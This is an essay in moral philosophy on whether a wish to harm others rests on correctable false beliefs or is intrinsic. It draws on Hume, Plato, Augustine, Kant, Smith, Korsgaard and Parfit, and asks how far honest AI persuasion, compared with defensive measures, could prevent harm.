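# Whether malicious preferences are intrinsic or rest on mistaken beliefs, and what follows for AI persuasion and defence

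## What it means for a harmful preference to be intrinsic or mistaken

A malicious preference is a preference that other people come to harm, either as a goal in itself or as a step towards something else. Most such preferences never lead to harm, but a few people want to kill on a large scale. Where their preference comes from determines whether better information or advice could change what they want, or whether others have to stop the attack. A man who wants to bomb a town because he wrongly thinks its people are about to bomb his own might drop the plan once he learns the truth. A man who just likes the idea of the townspeople dying has no such error to correct. Honest advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system could therefore reform only some of these people, while defences against attack don't depend on reforming anyone.

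### Ends, means and Hume

A desire is intrinsic if its holder wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it for what it leads to. A desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if it is even partly for the thing's own sake, and gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. Malice can be mixed in the same way, as when a guard beats a prisoner to get a confession and also enjoys the beating.

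Some harmful preferences are neither intrinsic nor mistaken, because an instrumental aim can rest on true beliefs. An heir who wants a rich uncle dead for the inheritance may be right that he would inherit. Telling him the truth wouldn't change what he wants, because he already knows it, but changing the will might.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of what information can do to a desire. On Hume's view, we use reason to discover what exists and what causes what, but these discoveries move us to act only if we already care about the outcome. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world, whereas a passion (Hume's word for desires and emotions) represents nothing. Anger is a state a person is in, much like thirst, so it can't be false. Philosophers now often make a related point by saying that beliefs and desires differ in "direction of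 fit", meaning that a belief succeeds when it matches the world and a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. They still disagree about what that comparison literally means.

Hume allowed that a desire can go wrong in two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't work. In both cases, Hume thought the fault lay in the judgement and expected the desire to end once the person saw the error. For example, someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious stops wanting it when they learn that it tastes foul. Without such an error, reason cannot correct a desire, so Hume accepted that a person could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable.

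Some philosophers reject the separation between intrinsic and mistaken preferences. If desiring something means seeing it as good in some way, as the thesis known as the guise of the good holds, then even the cruellest desire involves a view of its object that might be false.

Resentment, which Hume also described, complicates the contrast between intrinsic and mistaken aims. People who suffer an injury often want the offender to suffer in return, with no thought of any advantage to themselves. That preference is intrinsic, but it depends on the belief that this particular person did the injury. If the avenger learns that he has the wrong man, he should lose the wish to hurt him. His preference is therefore both intrinsic and belief-dependent, meaning that correcting a particular false belief would remove it.

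### Four sources of harmful aims

The simplest source of a mistaken harmful preference is a factual error. For example, a militia leader wants to kill the people across the river because he believes they are about to attack. He wants them dead for the sake of safety, but killing them won't provide it if they aren't planning an attack. This is the most hopeful case for correction, since both sides could in principle check the evidence.

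A moral mistake differs from a factual one. Someone who thinks that a group of people "deserve endless pain" may have all the ordinary facts right, including what those people did, why they did it and how much pain hurts. The error, if it is one, is in concluding that what they did deserves this punishment. Learning more facts about them may not change that conclusion, but an argument about punishment might.

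A desire can also begin in a false belief and outlive it. A boy might join an armed group at sixteen because he has heard that the neighbours burned down his school, spend ten years among friends who celebrate every raid, and then learn that the fire was an accident. He may believe this completely and still want the neighbours dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism, proposed by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, that could explain this. A small child wants food and comfort, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. Through reward-based learning, the child comes to want her presence for its own sake, without needing to notice that she is useful. It seems plausible that hatred forms in this way too, though the example of the child doesn't show that it does. If it does, correcting the original belief won't remove the hatred, which no longer depends on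 it.

Finally, some harmful preferences never rested on a belief about the victim's guilt or plans. Sadism, the enjoyment of another's suffering, is the obvious candidate. Most people feel distress after hurting an innocent person, but the psychologists Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) describe others who find cruelty pleasant or exciting and may seek chances to inflict it. A sadist does need some beliefs, for instance that the victim is really in pain, but those beliefs are true, and confirming them would only add to the pleasure.

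### Whether a moral mistake is a false belief

Calling "they deserve endless pain" a mistake assumes that moral claims can be mistaken. Moral realists think they can, because they believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. But realism can be true even if people can't discover those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that if facts don't depend on our thinking, we could all be wrong about them. A realist can therefore be sure that the fanatic is wrong and still have no way to show him.

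The opponents of realism disagree with each other about what has gone wrong with the fanatic:

- Noncognitivists hold that moral statements don't typically express beliefs. They express attitudes closer to desire or disapproval, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* puts it. On this view the fanatic has no false moral belief to correct, though he may have false factual ones underneath.
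- Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth and always miss. The fanatic's belief is then untrue, but so is the belief that torturing his victims would be wrong. Correcting him takes away his justification and puts no moral objection in its place.
- Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that they depend on people's attitudes, somewhat as the price of a diamond does. Whether the fanatic is mistaken then depends on whose attitudes count. If they are his own, he may well be right by his own standard.

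A moral aim can rest on a false belief even if realism is wrong, since error theorists also call the fanatic's belief untrue. But the idea of a moral mistake is incompatible with noncognitivism in its plain form, which denies that moral judgements express beliefs. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 69% accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards noncognitivism, while 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism. These results don't settle the matter, but they suggest that treating some cruel convictions as errors is a respectable position.

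A second disagreement may matter more in practice. Internalists about moral motivation think that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, while externalists think that it can bring none. Respondents to the same poll split almost evenly, with 41% favouring internalism and 39% externalism. Suppose the fanatic comes to agree that his victims deserve no pain. If externalists are right, he could want their suffering just as much as before. Even if internalists are right, his new motivation might be too weak to outweigh that desire.

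### The correction test

A natural way to test whether a preference depends on a false belief is to correct the belief, hold everything else constant, and see whether the preference disappears. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed something similar to identify which desires it is good for a person to satisfy. Brandt's answer was the desires that would survive a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". This correction test is more modest, because it removes one error at a time and doesn't try to work out what a perfectly informed person would want.

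Martin, an invented man, wants everyone in a neighbouring town dead. He gives three reasons: the town is preparing to raid his village, its people set the fire that killed his brother, and they are heretics, who deserve to die.

1. Measure the preference before changing anything, for example by asking Martin what he would give up to see the town destroyed. The same question has to come back after each correction, because the way of asking can itself change the answer. In a classic experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people who chose one of two bets would often offer more money for the other.
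2. Correct the belief about the raid and nothing else. Suppose Martin learned of the raid from a letter, and someone proves to him that it is a forgery. If he no longer wants the town destroyed, the preference depended on that mistake and the test is over. If he wants it less than before, fear was part of his motive.
3. If the preference remains, correct the belief about the fire. Faulty wiring killed his brother. If Martin now loses interest in the town, what was left was a wish for revenge, which was intrinsic and still depended on an error.
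4. If he still wants them dead, argue with him about heresy. There is no forged letter to produce this time, and it may never be clear whether he has seen a mistake or just changed his attitude.
5. Whatever survives all of this doesn't depend on any of the three beliefs. It could be a hatred that has outlived its origin, or an appetite for cruelty. The test can't tell these apart, but Martin's past might. If he was hurting people for fun long before the fire, appetite is the better guess.

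Even in a hypothetical case, correcting beliefs one at a time can mislead. Suppose that Martin's belief in the raid and his belief in the arson would each be enough, alone, to make him want the town destroyed. If a tester corrects only one, Martin still wants the town destroyed because of the other. A tester who tried each correction separately would conclude that neither belief mattered, even though correcting both would remove the preference. With three beliefs there are eight combinations of kept and corrected, and a tester can't try them all on Martin, because he can't go back to believing in the raid after he has seen through the letter.

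This test is harder to apply to real people, who resist correction, particularly from someone they count as an enemy. If Martin still wants the town destroyed after hearing the evidence, he may simply not believe it, in which case the correction hasn't tested whether his preference depends on the mistaken belief. People also lie about their motives. A prisoner who hopes for release has good reason to claim a change of heart, and a sadist has reason to say he wants justice, because that sounds better than pleasure. One useful sign is whether Martin produces a new grievance each time he loses an old one. If he does, the grievances probably weren't much of the reason he wants the town destroyed.

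Holding everything else constant is almost impossible outside a thought experiment. The conversation that corrects Martin's belief takes time, during which his anger may cool, and it may also humiliate him or give him someone to trust. A desire can also stay the same while its effect on behaviour varies with mood or tiredness, so a week without harmful behaviour is little evidence that the desire has changed. A single conversion is therefore weak evidence about what the convert's preference depended on. Comparing people who received a correction with similar people who didn't would give better evidence, but only about the average effect, not the effect on Martin.

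### Intrinsic, fixed and common

Even if some people want harm for its own sake, it doesn't follow that nothing can change them or that such people are common. People who discuss cruelty often draw both conclusions, but each of the three claims needs separate evidence.

A preference is intrinsic if its object is wanted for its own sake, and fixed if nothing available would change it. Many intrinsic preferences aren't fixed. A man can love a football team for its own sake for twenty years and then stop caring. If desires can form through association with rewards, they can presumably also weaken when the rewards stop. Reasoning might also change what someone wants intrinsically. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that believing you would want something if you were rational tends to produce an intrinsic desire for it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a desire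 is hard to tell from a wish to do whatever is rational. None of this shows that treatment or argument can change sadism in particular, but a sadist's enjoyment doesn't by itself show that his preference is fixed.

A preference can depend entirely on a false belief and still be fixed, if nothing available would change the belief. For example, a cult member may read every contrary fact as part of a plot against the cult. Evidence could in principle correct this mistake, but it may not do so in practice. The cult member's idealised preferences, meaning those they would have if fully informed and clear-headed, might not include the harmful aim, but that would not make the actual person any easier to persuade.

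Even if reason can't condemn intrinsic malice and some people feel it, we can't infer from this how common it is. Hume thought that reason could not condemn a wish for the world's destruction, but he doubted that anyone had ever felt pure, unprovoked malice. Buckels and colleagues disagree with that doubt, and treat the craving for cruelty as a trait that some people have and others lack. Even if they are right, most people who plan mass killing might be frightened or vengeful rather than sadistic.

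### What persuasion and defence each need

Non-manipulative persuasion means changing someone's mind with true information and sound arguments that they can check for themselves. It can remove a malicious preference if the preference depends on a false belief and the person will accept the correction. A preference that doesn't depend on an error might still change through something else, such as treatment, new company or reflection on what sort of person one wants to be. If the preference is fixed, even wise advice fails. A defensive measure is anything that makes attacks fail, do less damage or become harder to attempt. It can work whether or not the attacker's preference can be changed. A filter that keeps poison out of a building protects the people inside whether Martin fears a raid, wants revenge or enjoys the thought of them choking. But the filter doesn't change what he wants, so he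 may try again some other way, whereas a successful correction removes the preference itself. Which approach prevents more harm depends partly on how many would-be attackers there are and how much damage one of them could do alone.

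## Plato's Meno and Augustine's pears: whether anyone wants what is bad

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly wants what is bad. If he is right, every malicious preference rests on a mistake, and learning the truth might change the person's mind. Nearly eight centuries later, Augustine of Hippo, a bishop in Roman North Africa, described stealing some pears as a boy for no reason except that stealing was wrong. Philosophers still disagree about whether Augustine's story is a counterexample to Socrates, and about whether anyone can want something without seeing some good in it.

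### The argument in the Meno

Meno, a young visitor to Athens, proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates thinks the first half of this definition is idle, because everyone desires good things. Meno disagrees. Some people desire bad things, he thinks, and some of those people know that the things are bad. In the translation on Perseus, Socrates answers him in these steps:

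1. Anyone who desires a bad thing either thinks it is good or knows it is bad.
2. People who think it is good really desire something good. They have picked the wrong object out of ignorance.
3. To desire a thing is to want to have it. So people who desire what they know to be bad want to have it while knowing that it will harm them.
4. People who suffer harm are miserable to the extent that they suffer it, and miserable people are unhappy.
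5. Nobody wants to be miserable and unhappy.
6. So nobody desires a thing that they know to be bad.

Meno perhaps gives in too quickly. Even if nobody wants misery, people might still want things they know will make them miserable. Socrates' argument assumes that people stop wanting a thing once they see that it will harm them, but he gives no evidence for this. Schmid's *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* calls it a somewhat dubious claim about human psychology, and mentions a smoker who lights another cigarette knowing that, all things considered, this is bad. She wants the cigarette without wanting the damage to her lungs.

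The argument also doesn't yet cover harm to other people, because "bad" here means bad for the person who gets the thing. In *The "prudential paradox"*, Brickhouse and Smith (2010) use the title phrase for Socrates' claim that nobody acts against their knowledge of what is best for themselves, and they separate it from his moral paradox, which concerns wrongdoing. Martin, the invented villager who wants a neighbouring town destroyed, could accept all six steps and point out that the harm will fall on the town.

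### What the Gorgias adds

For his argument to apply to Martin, Socrates needs the further premise that people who treat others unjustly harm themselves. He defends it in the *Gorgias* against Polus, a young rhetorician who envies tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. In *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925), Socrates starts with ordinary examples. A patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth. In the same way, a tyrant who has someone killed wants the benefit he expects from the death. If the killing leaves him worse off, he has done what he thought best without doing what he wanted.

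Polus and Socrates disagree about whether wrongdoing leaves the wrongdoer worse off. Polus offers the example of Archelaus, the king of Macedonia, who got his uncle and his cousin drunk and murdered them. He then drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus considers Archelaus happy. Socrates replies that if Archelaus is unjust he must be wretched, and that escaping punishment makes him more wretched.

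Socrates then gets Polus to agree that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. They also agree that one thing is more shameful than another only if it is more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong isn't more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful, and nobody would choose the more harmful of the two. Later in the dialogue, Socrates treats it as agreed that nobody does wrong because they wish to.

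But Socrates never shows whom the wrongdoing harms. Polus might think it shameful to drown a child because of what happens to the child. Socrates has just said that bodies can be beautiful because they delight the people who look at them. Acts could likewise be shameful because of their effect on other people, in which case Archelaus can admit that his crimes were shameful and deny that they harmed him.

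Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, give Socrates a better argument. On their reading, people want whatever would seem best to them once they had reflected on all their beliefs and desires and made them consistent. We already talk about beliefs in this way. If a friend scorns a colleague she has long cherished, we might tell her she doesn't really think that. Socrates has found that everyone he questions wants to live well, and that on reflection they give up the idea that an unjust person can live well. He therefore expects that tyrants also want to act justly, although they may not realise it.

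Brown and Shaw accept that this is an inference from the people Socrates has met, and that a new case could undermine it. The *Gorgias* doesn't rule out one such case, a tyrant whose cruelty is consistent with everything else he believes and wants.

Even Polus, who loses the argument, doesn't seem to change much. Just after conceding that a tyrant can fail to do what he wants, he asks whether Socrates wouldn't envy a man who could put people to death as he pleased. When he agrees that nobody would choose to do wrong, he adds "by this argument at least". Polus is a character in a dialogue, so his stubbornness isn't evidence about real people, but it is easy to recognise. According to *Everyone Desires the Good*, Socrates says that everyone desires the good partly to get people to inquire into which of their apparent goods are real, which could work on someone who is prepared to inquire.

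### Augustine's theft

In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls how he and a group of friends robbed a pear tree near his family's vineyard late one night when he was fifteen. They carried off great loads of fruit, ate a little and threw the rest to the pigs. Augustine wasn't poor or hungry, he already had better pears, and the stolen ones neither looked nor tasted good. He concludes that he must have wanted the theft itself, and writes that he loved "not that for which I erred, but the error itself".

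Augustine finds it hard to believe that anyone does wrong for its own sake. When we ask why a man committed murder, he says, we expect to hear that he wanted the victim's wife or property, feared him, or was taking revenge. Nobody would believe that he killed for the sake of killing. Augustine even finds a motive for Catiline, a Roman conspirator with a reputation for pointless cruelty. Catiline supposedly practised cruelty to keep his hand and heart from growing idle, and Augustine adds that he needed the practice to seize Rome, win power and wealth, and stop fearing the law. Augustine himself seems to have had no such further aim when he stole the pears at fifteen.

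Augustine therefore looks for some good he might have seen in the theft, and finds two candidates, freedom and company. He thinks every vice is a poor imitation of something that belongs to God. Cruel rulers, for example, want to be feared, although only God is truly to be feared. In the same way, a boy who breaks a rule and gets away with it is imitating God's power to do anything. As for company, Augustine insists that he would never have stolen the pears alone. He remembers that the boys laughed at the thought of the people they were deceiving, and that each was ashamed to hold back when the others said "let us do it". In those years he also boasted of sins he hadn't committed, so that his friends wouldn't look down on him for his innocence.

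Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought motives like these solved the problem. As Schmid explains, Aquinas held that nobody wants evil as their main object. On this view, Augustine mainly wanted to behave like his friends, experience something, or break a rule, and he stole the pears to do so.

Robert O'Connell objected in 1969 that the two motives don't fit together, because a boy who wanted to prove that he answered to nobody would not care so much about what the gang thought. Scott MacDonald has suggested that neither motive was strong enough to move Augustine without the other. Gareth Matthews thinks that the company only loosened the boys' inhibitions, so that they dared to do what they already wanted. Schmid finds both answers unsatisfactory because they treat the other boys as a condition for Augustine's own act, whereas the boys stole the pears together.

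The conflict may be less serious than O'Connell and Schmid think. Teenagers who want to look fearless usually want somebody to see it, and people often act on conflicting motives. Schmid's own explanation is that each person in a group can have an ordinary reason for taking part while the group does something that none of them sees any point in. He imagines one bored boy jumping the fence, another picking up a ladder and another noticing the pigs, until they have stripped the tree without anyone planning it.

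That would make the theft aimless, but Schmid thinks a group can also aim at what is wrong. Augustine later knew some students in Carthage who called themselves the "Subverters" and humiliated strangers for fun. A member of a gang like this wants to belong, which is an ordinary wish. But the gang sets itself apart by doing what everyone else condemns, so its members have to choose acts that are wrong. Schmid admits that he isn't recovering what Augustine meant, and the boy with the ladder is his invention. If gangs do work like this, though, it would be no use proving to a member that his victims have done nothing to deserve it, because he already knows that. He might be more likely to stop if he found other friends.

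The story is fairly weak evidence that people can want evil for its own sake. Augustine wrote it more than twenty-five years later as part of a prayer of repentance, and he had religious reasons to make his younger self look bad. He also says mostly that he loved the wrongness of the theft, which is different from loving the owner's loss. He mentions only once a "craving for others' loss" without any wish for profit or revenge. That is the closest he comes to describing an intrinsic malicious preference, and he ends by asking who could untangle such a knot.

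### The guise of the good

Aquinas's principle survives in modern philosophy as the guise of the good. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum, 2013) defines the usual form as the view that people think whatever they desire or pursue is good in some way. This is a much weaker claim than the one Socrates made to Meno, because it allows people to want things they know are bad for them overall. The smoker fits this view because she sees something good in satisfying her craving.

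One reason to accept the thesis is that it explains how a desire can give someone a reason to act. The philosopher Donald Davidson used the example of a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Suppose his desire supplies only the thought "I improve the taste". Nothing follows from that thought and his belief that sage will improve the taste about whether to add any. If the desire instead supplies the thought that improving the taste would be good, it follows that adding sage would be good, at least in that respect. The cook's action then makes sense as the conclusion of this reasoning.

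The obvious counterexample is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who cries "Evil be thou my Good" after his defeat. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tried to make sense of him. If Satan says that the good of a thing is that it's bad, we can ask him what is good about its being bad. He might reply that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that he keeps his liberty by refusing it. We can understand that answer, because a person might value liberty. Augustine thought he might have wanted much the same thing when he stole the pears. Anscombe's remarks started a debate that, as Oderberg observes in *All for the Good* (2015), nobody could easily have predicted at the time.

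### Stocker and Velleman on perverse desires

Michael Stocker attacked the guise of the good in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). His examples, as Tenenbaum summarises them, include perversity, depression and accidie, an old word for listless indifference to what one knows is worthwhile. A depressed man may see that it would be good to call a friend and have no desire to do it. He is a counterexample only to the more radical converse thesis, that people desire whatever they think good. A perverse person wants something because it is bad, and so is a direct counterexample to the guise of the good.

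The depressed man's case also supports externalism about moral motivation. Like him, a cruel man might see that kindness is good and not want to be kind.

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, explains why desires might be perverse even though beliefs can't be, at least not openly. Nobody can believe the sentence "I am five inches taller than I really am". We can assume it for the sake of argument, but to believe something is to try to get the truth right, and this sentence couldn't be true. If desiring were also an attempt to get right what is worth bringing about, nobody could desire something they considered unworthy of desire. Velleman accepts that desire aims at what is attainable, since we can't desire what we think is impossible or has already happened, but he sees no reason to think it also aims at what is good. He adds that young children want things long before they understand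 that something can be worth wanting.

Velleman criticizes Anscombe for describing "a rather sappy Satan", who rejects goodness only because he values liberty and glory, and so still loves the good. If this Satan came to believe that evil was good, he would be "just another well-intentioned fool". Velleman's own Satan wants things that he knows don't deserve approval.

Velleman's other main example is a man in despair who, after a terrible disappointment, stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes his crockery. He smashes it because doing so is worthless, and in his despair that makes sense to him. He isn't trying to feel better, since that seems as pointless to him as everything else. If he thought that smashing plates was good for people in his condition, he would stop.

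Defenders of the guise of the good can reasonably reply that the despairing man sees smashing plates as fitting, or as true to how he feels, in a way that washing them wouldn't be. That could be the good he sees in it, even if he would hate to hear it called good. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, draws on Kierkegaard and Anscombe to argue against Velleman about this kind of despair. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend a version on which people do what seems to them good or the least bad thing available. They admit that this seems contrary to moral experience, but think it can survive counterexamples from life and fiction.

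The critics' best answer is that this defence makes the thesis too easy to satisfy. If fitting my mood counts as a way of being good, it is hard to think of a desire that wouldn't pass. Bernard Williams made the related objection that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* reconstructs this objection and rejects two kinds of answer to it.

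Real cases don't settle the matter either. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell, 2018) describes a man called Dave who knelt in front of an approaching car, though he couldn't remember feeling any sadness. The driver stopped in time and demanded to know what he was doing, and Dave said he didn't know. Critics can point out that he couldn't name anything good about it. But Dave also said that kneeling there had struck him as what he should do, which sounds a lot like seeing it as good.

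A weak version of the guise of the good may well be true, since almost any desire can satisfy it. But the weaker the version, the less it helps us determine whether malicious people are making a mistake.

### Kant on the diabolical will

Immanuel Kant also denied that human beings pursue evil for evil's sake. He does say in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that human beings are evil by nature, but *Radical Evil* (2018) explains that he is referring to the kind of willing that lies behind any immoral act, however small. He doesn't mean that we are all inclined to terrible acts. For example, a borrower who keeps the money knows that he ought to repay it, but puts his own interests first and excuses himself from doing so.

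Kant rejected two other explanations of evil. He argued that it can't come from our bodily desires alone, because we aren't responsible for having them. Nor can it come from a corruption of our moral reason, because reason can't destroy the authority of its own law. A being that made defiance of the moral law its motive would be diabolical, but Kant thought no human being was like that, since even the worst criminal recognises the law he breaks.

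Kant drew this conclusion from his theory of what it is to be a responsible agent, not from studying criminals. The theory offers little to persuade someone who doubts that every torturer recognises the moral law. Even if Kant is right, he has excluded only the motive of defying morality for the sake of defiance. His theory still allows for a man who tortures people because he enjoys it, since that man puts his own pleasure first, just as the borrower puts money first.

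### The sadist's true belief

Even if every desire aims at an apparent good, it doesn't follow that every malicious desire rests on a mistake, because some apparent goods are real. Buckels and colleagues hold that some people find cruelty pleasant. If so, the good that a sadist sees in hurting someone may be his own pleasure, which he correctly expects to get. The militia leader who wrongly expects an attack also sees a good in killing, namely safety, but he is mistaken about it. The guise of the good holds for both men, but more knowledge would help only with the militia leader.

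Socrates would say that the sadist is mistaken about his own interests, since doing injustice is the greatest evil that can befall him. If so, the sadist has something to learn. But he would have to accept that a bad character is worse for him than giving up his favourite pleasure, and the argument that defeated Polus doesn't prove that this is true. Another philosopher might tell him that pleasure in cruelty isn't good in any way. If Velleman is right that people can desire what they think is bad, the sadist could agree and still want the pleasure.

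By his own account, Augustine once loved wrongdoing for its own sake and later stopped, so his preference was intrinsic but not fixed. He credits God with melting his sin away like ice. He also thought he wouldn't have robbed the tree without his friends. Neither explanation depends on his learning anything new about the pears, their owner or the wrongness of theft, all of which he understood well enough at fifteen.

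Information can still affect what a sadist does. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Polus to imagine him in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm, boasting that he can kill anyone he likes. Polus doesn't envy him this power, because a man who used it would certainly be punished. A sadist who learned that the police were watching him might leave his dagger at home for the same reason, even if he wanted to use it as much as ever.

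## Caligula: whether a fully informed person could still want to cause suffering

A sadist who correctly expects to enjoy hurting someone might still have something to learn about ethics or his other interests. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, imagined a man who seems to have nothing left to learn, and named him after Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. According to the summary in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents* (Barros, 2019), this Caligula's one policy in life is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is also "ideally coherent", meaning that his aims don't conflict, he picks effective ways to achieve them, and he makes no mistakes about what his victims feel or what his acts will cause.

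If someone like Caligula could learn all the relevant facts, think clearly and still want to cause suffering, his preference would be reflectively stable. True information and good reasoning then couldn't remove every malicious preference, even in principle. If no such person is possible, everyone who wants to cause suffering has made a mistake somewhere, and a patient enough adviser could in principle find it.

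If a fully informed Caligula is possible, he refutes the claim that all malice rests on error, so philosophers who defend that claim have to explain what he has got wrong. They can't point to a false belief about his victims, because he has none. The guise of the good, which holds that people see some good in what they do, doesn't help either, because he could see some good in what he does without being mistaken.

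### Smith's argument that rational people would agree

Michael Smith argued in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral facts, if there are any, give everyone reasons to act, whatever they happen to want.
2. What people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational. They would then have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, they would imagine their options vividly, and their desires would form a coherent whole.
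3. If fully rational people still wanted different things, their reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which is arbitrary. So there are reasons only if fully rational people would converge on the same desires.
4. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, even on questions that once looked deadlocked. The best explanation is that people who reason well discover the same moral truths.
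5. We can therefore be fairly confident that fully rational people would converge, for instance on wanting others to flourish.

Caligula wants the opposite, so if Smith is right, Caligula can't be fully rational. Smith's argument has to cover every possible rational being. If people agreed only because they happened to share a starting point, a Caligula who started elsewhere wouldn't be making a mistake.

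*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) rejects both the third and fourth steps. Sobel prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and thinks this gives him a reason to choose chocolate even if other rational people would choose vanilla. If reasons required everyone's desires to converge, and they didn't, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

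Smith replied that rational people can agree about what to do given a certain taste, even if they don't share it. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. But Sobel points out that this works only if they also agree about which preferences are mere tastes. Gibbard had contrasted tastes with ideals. He dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Caligula could hold the opposite ideal and want to go on tormenting people even if he stopped enjoying it. Smith would have to show that information and coherence would remove this ideal, and it isn't clear why they would.

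The historical evidence in the fourth step is also weak. Sobel notes that many past agreements rested on factual errors, religious authority or force, or were reached with people badly placed to object. They also mostly involved people who already shared a moral vocabulary. To support his claim, Smith needs cases in which facts and logic led people with radically different values to agree. He also needs agreement among all possible agents, not just actual ones. Otherwise it would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

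In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now concludes that his original attempt to vindicate morality "is a failure". To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers: Shinger, a utilitarian, and Shcanlon, who thinks morality depends on a kind of contract between people. Each studies the other's premises, rejects them and ends up with a consistent view. To say which of them has reasoned badly, we would need to know which premises are credible. We can't just pick the premises that lead to the right desires, because his argument was meant to establish which desires are right. For the same reason, we can't dismiss Caligula's premises merely because they lead to cruelty.

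### Smith's newer argument

Smith now starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts to satisfy its desires in the light of its beliefs. He thinks that some kinds of thing come with their own standard for what counts as a good one. A good parasite feeds successfully off its host, and a good agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. An agent can't do this reliably if its later self undoes its plans or other agents get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would live among other ideal agents, and that they would all want everyone to have the abilities needed to pursue their aims and want not to interfere with anyone who was doing so.

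Smith describes this in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* as a more limited kind of convergence. Ideal agents could lead very different lives, but each would have those two desires. Caligula has neither, so he is a defective agent.

Caligula might accept this and not mind. A tapeworm that doesn't harm its host may be a poor parasite, but it doesn't obviously follow that it should harm its host. The philosopher David Enoch raises this kind of objection to attempts to derive ethics from agency. Even if being an agent requires certain commitments, someone can ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who acts in much the same way without those commitments.

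Caligula may also be so powerful that nobody can interfere with him. Smith replies that this kind of success is fragile, because Caligula would lack that power in slightly different circumstances. But that seems to give Caligula a reason to protect his power, not to want other people to succeed.

### Korsgaard's argument that reasons are shared

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, asks in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992, what gives morality the right to make demands on us, particularly when they are hard to meet. Her answer would make Caligula inconsistent:

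1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, they rely on some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a soldier or a friend.
3. They need such ideas because they are reflective beings who have to act for reasons. So anyone who treats anything as a reason must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose in this way.
4. Reasons are public. Words can't have a meaning that only one person could ever understand, and in the same way reasons can't have force for only one person.
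5. So people who treat their own humanity as a source of reasons must treat everyone else's as a source of reasons too.

Korsgaard imagines a victim who asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. If he speaks her language, he can't hear this as mere noise. He has to admit that in her place he would not only dislike the treatment but also think the other person had a reason to stop. Korsgaard thinks he must therefore recognise that he has a reason to stop.

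But Caligula could understand his victim perfectly and still deny that her pain gives him any reason to stop. He can accept that she has every reason to escape, and that he would have the same reasons in her place. As Sobel points out, two people can discuss what reasons a third person has, and be right or wrong about it, without having those reasons themselves.

Reasons are then public in the sense that anyone can understand them. Korsgaard needs them to be public in the stronger sense that the victim's reason to avoid pain is also Caligula's reason to spare her. The comparison with language doesn't obviously support this, since understanding what someone wants doesn't require wanting it too. A torturer, for example, has to understand what his victims want in order to deny it to them. Barros also finds Korsgaard's position poorly supported.

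### Parfit's argument that some aims are irrational

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an aim could be irrational even if it fitted everything else a person wanted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his own, and that it will hurt just as much as on any other day. The example leads to an argument against Caligula:

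1. This man has no false beliefs, and his choices fit his preferences.
2. If all reasons came from a person's desires, he would now have no reason to avoid agony on Tuesday.
3. But he does have a reason, because agony is just as bad on a Tuesday.
4. So some reasons come from what agony is like, whatever the person wants.
5. If agony gives people reasons in this way, other people's agony may give Caligula a reason not to cause it.

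The philosopher Sharon Street disputes the third step. She thinks the man looks less irrational if his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged for that day. As Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street regards his earlier and later selves as effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. This is strange, but each self may know exactly what it wants. Chappell rejects Street's defence and prefers a different reading of the example.

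Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, the fifth step needs more support. The man with the odd preference ignores pain that he himself will feel, whereas Caligula may care about his own pain every day of the week. Someone would still have to show that other people's pain matters for Caligula in the way his own does. Korsgaard's argument has much the same gap.

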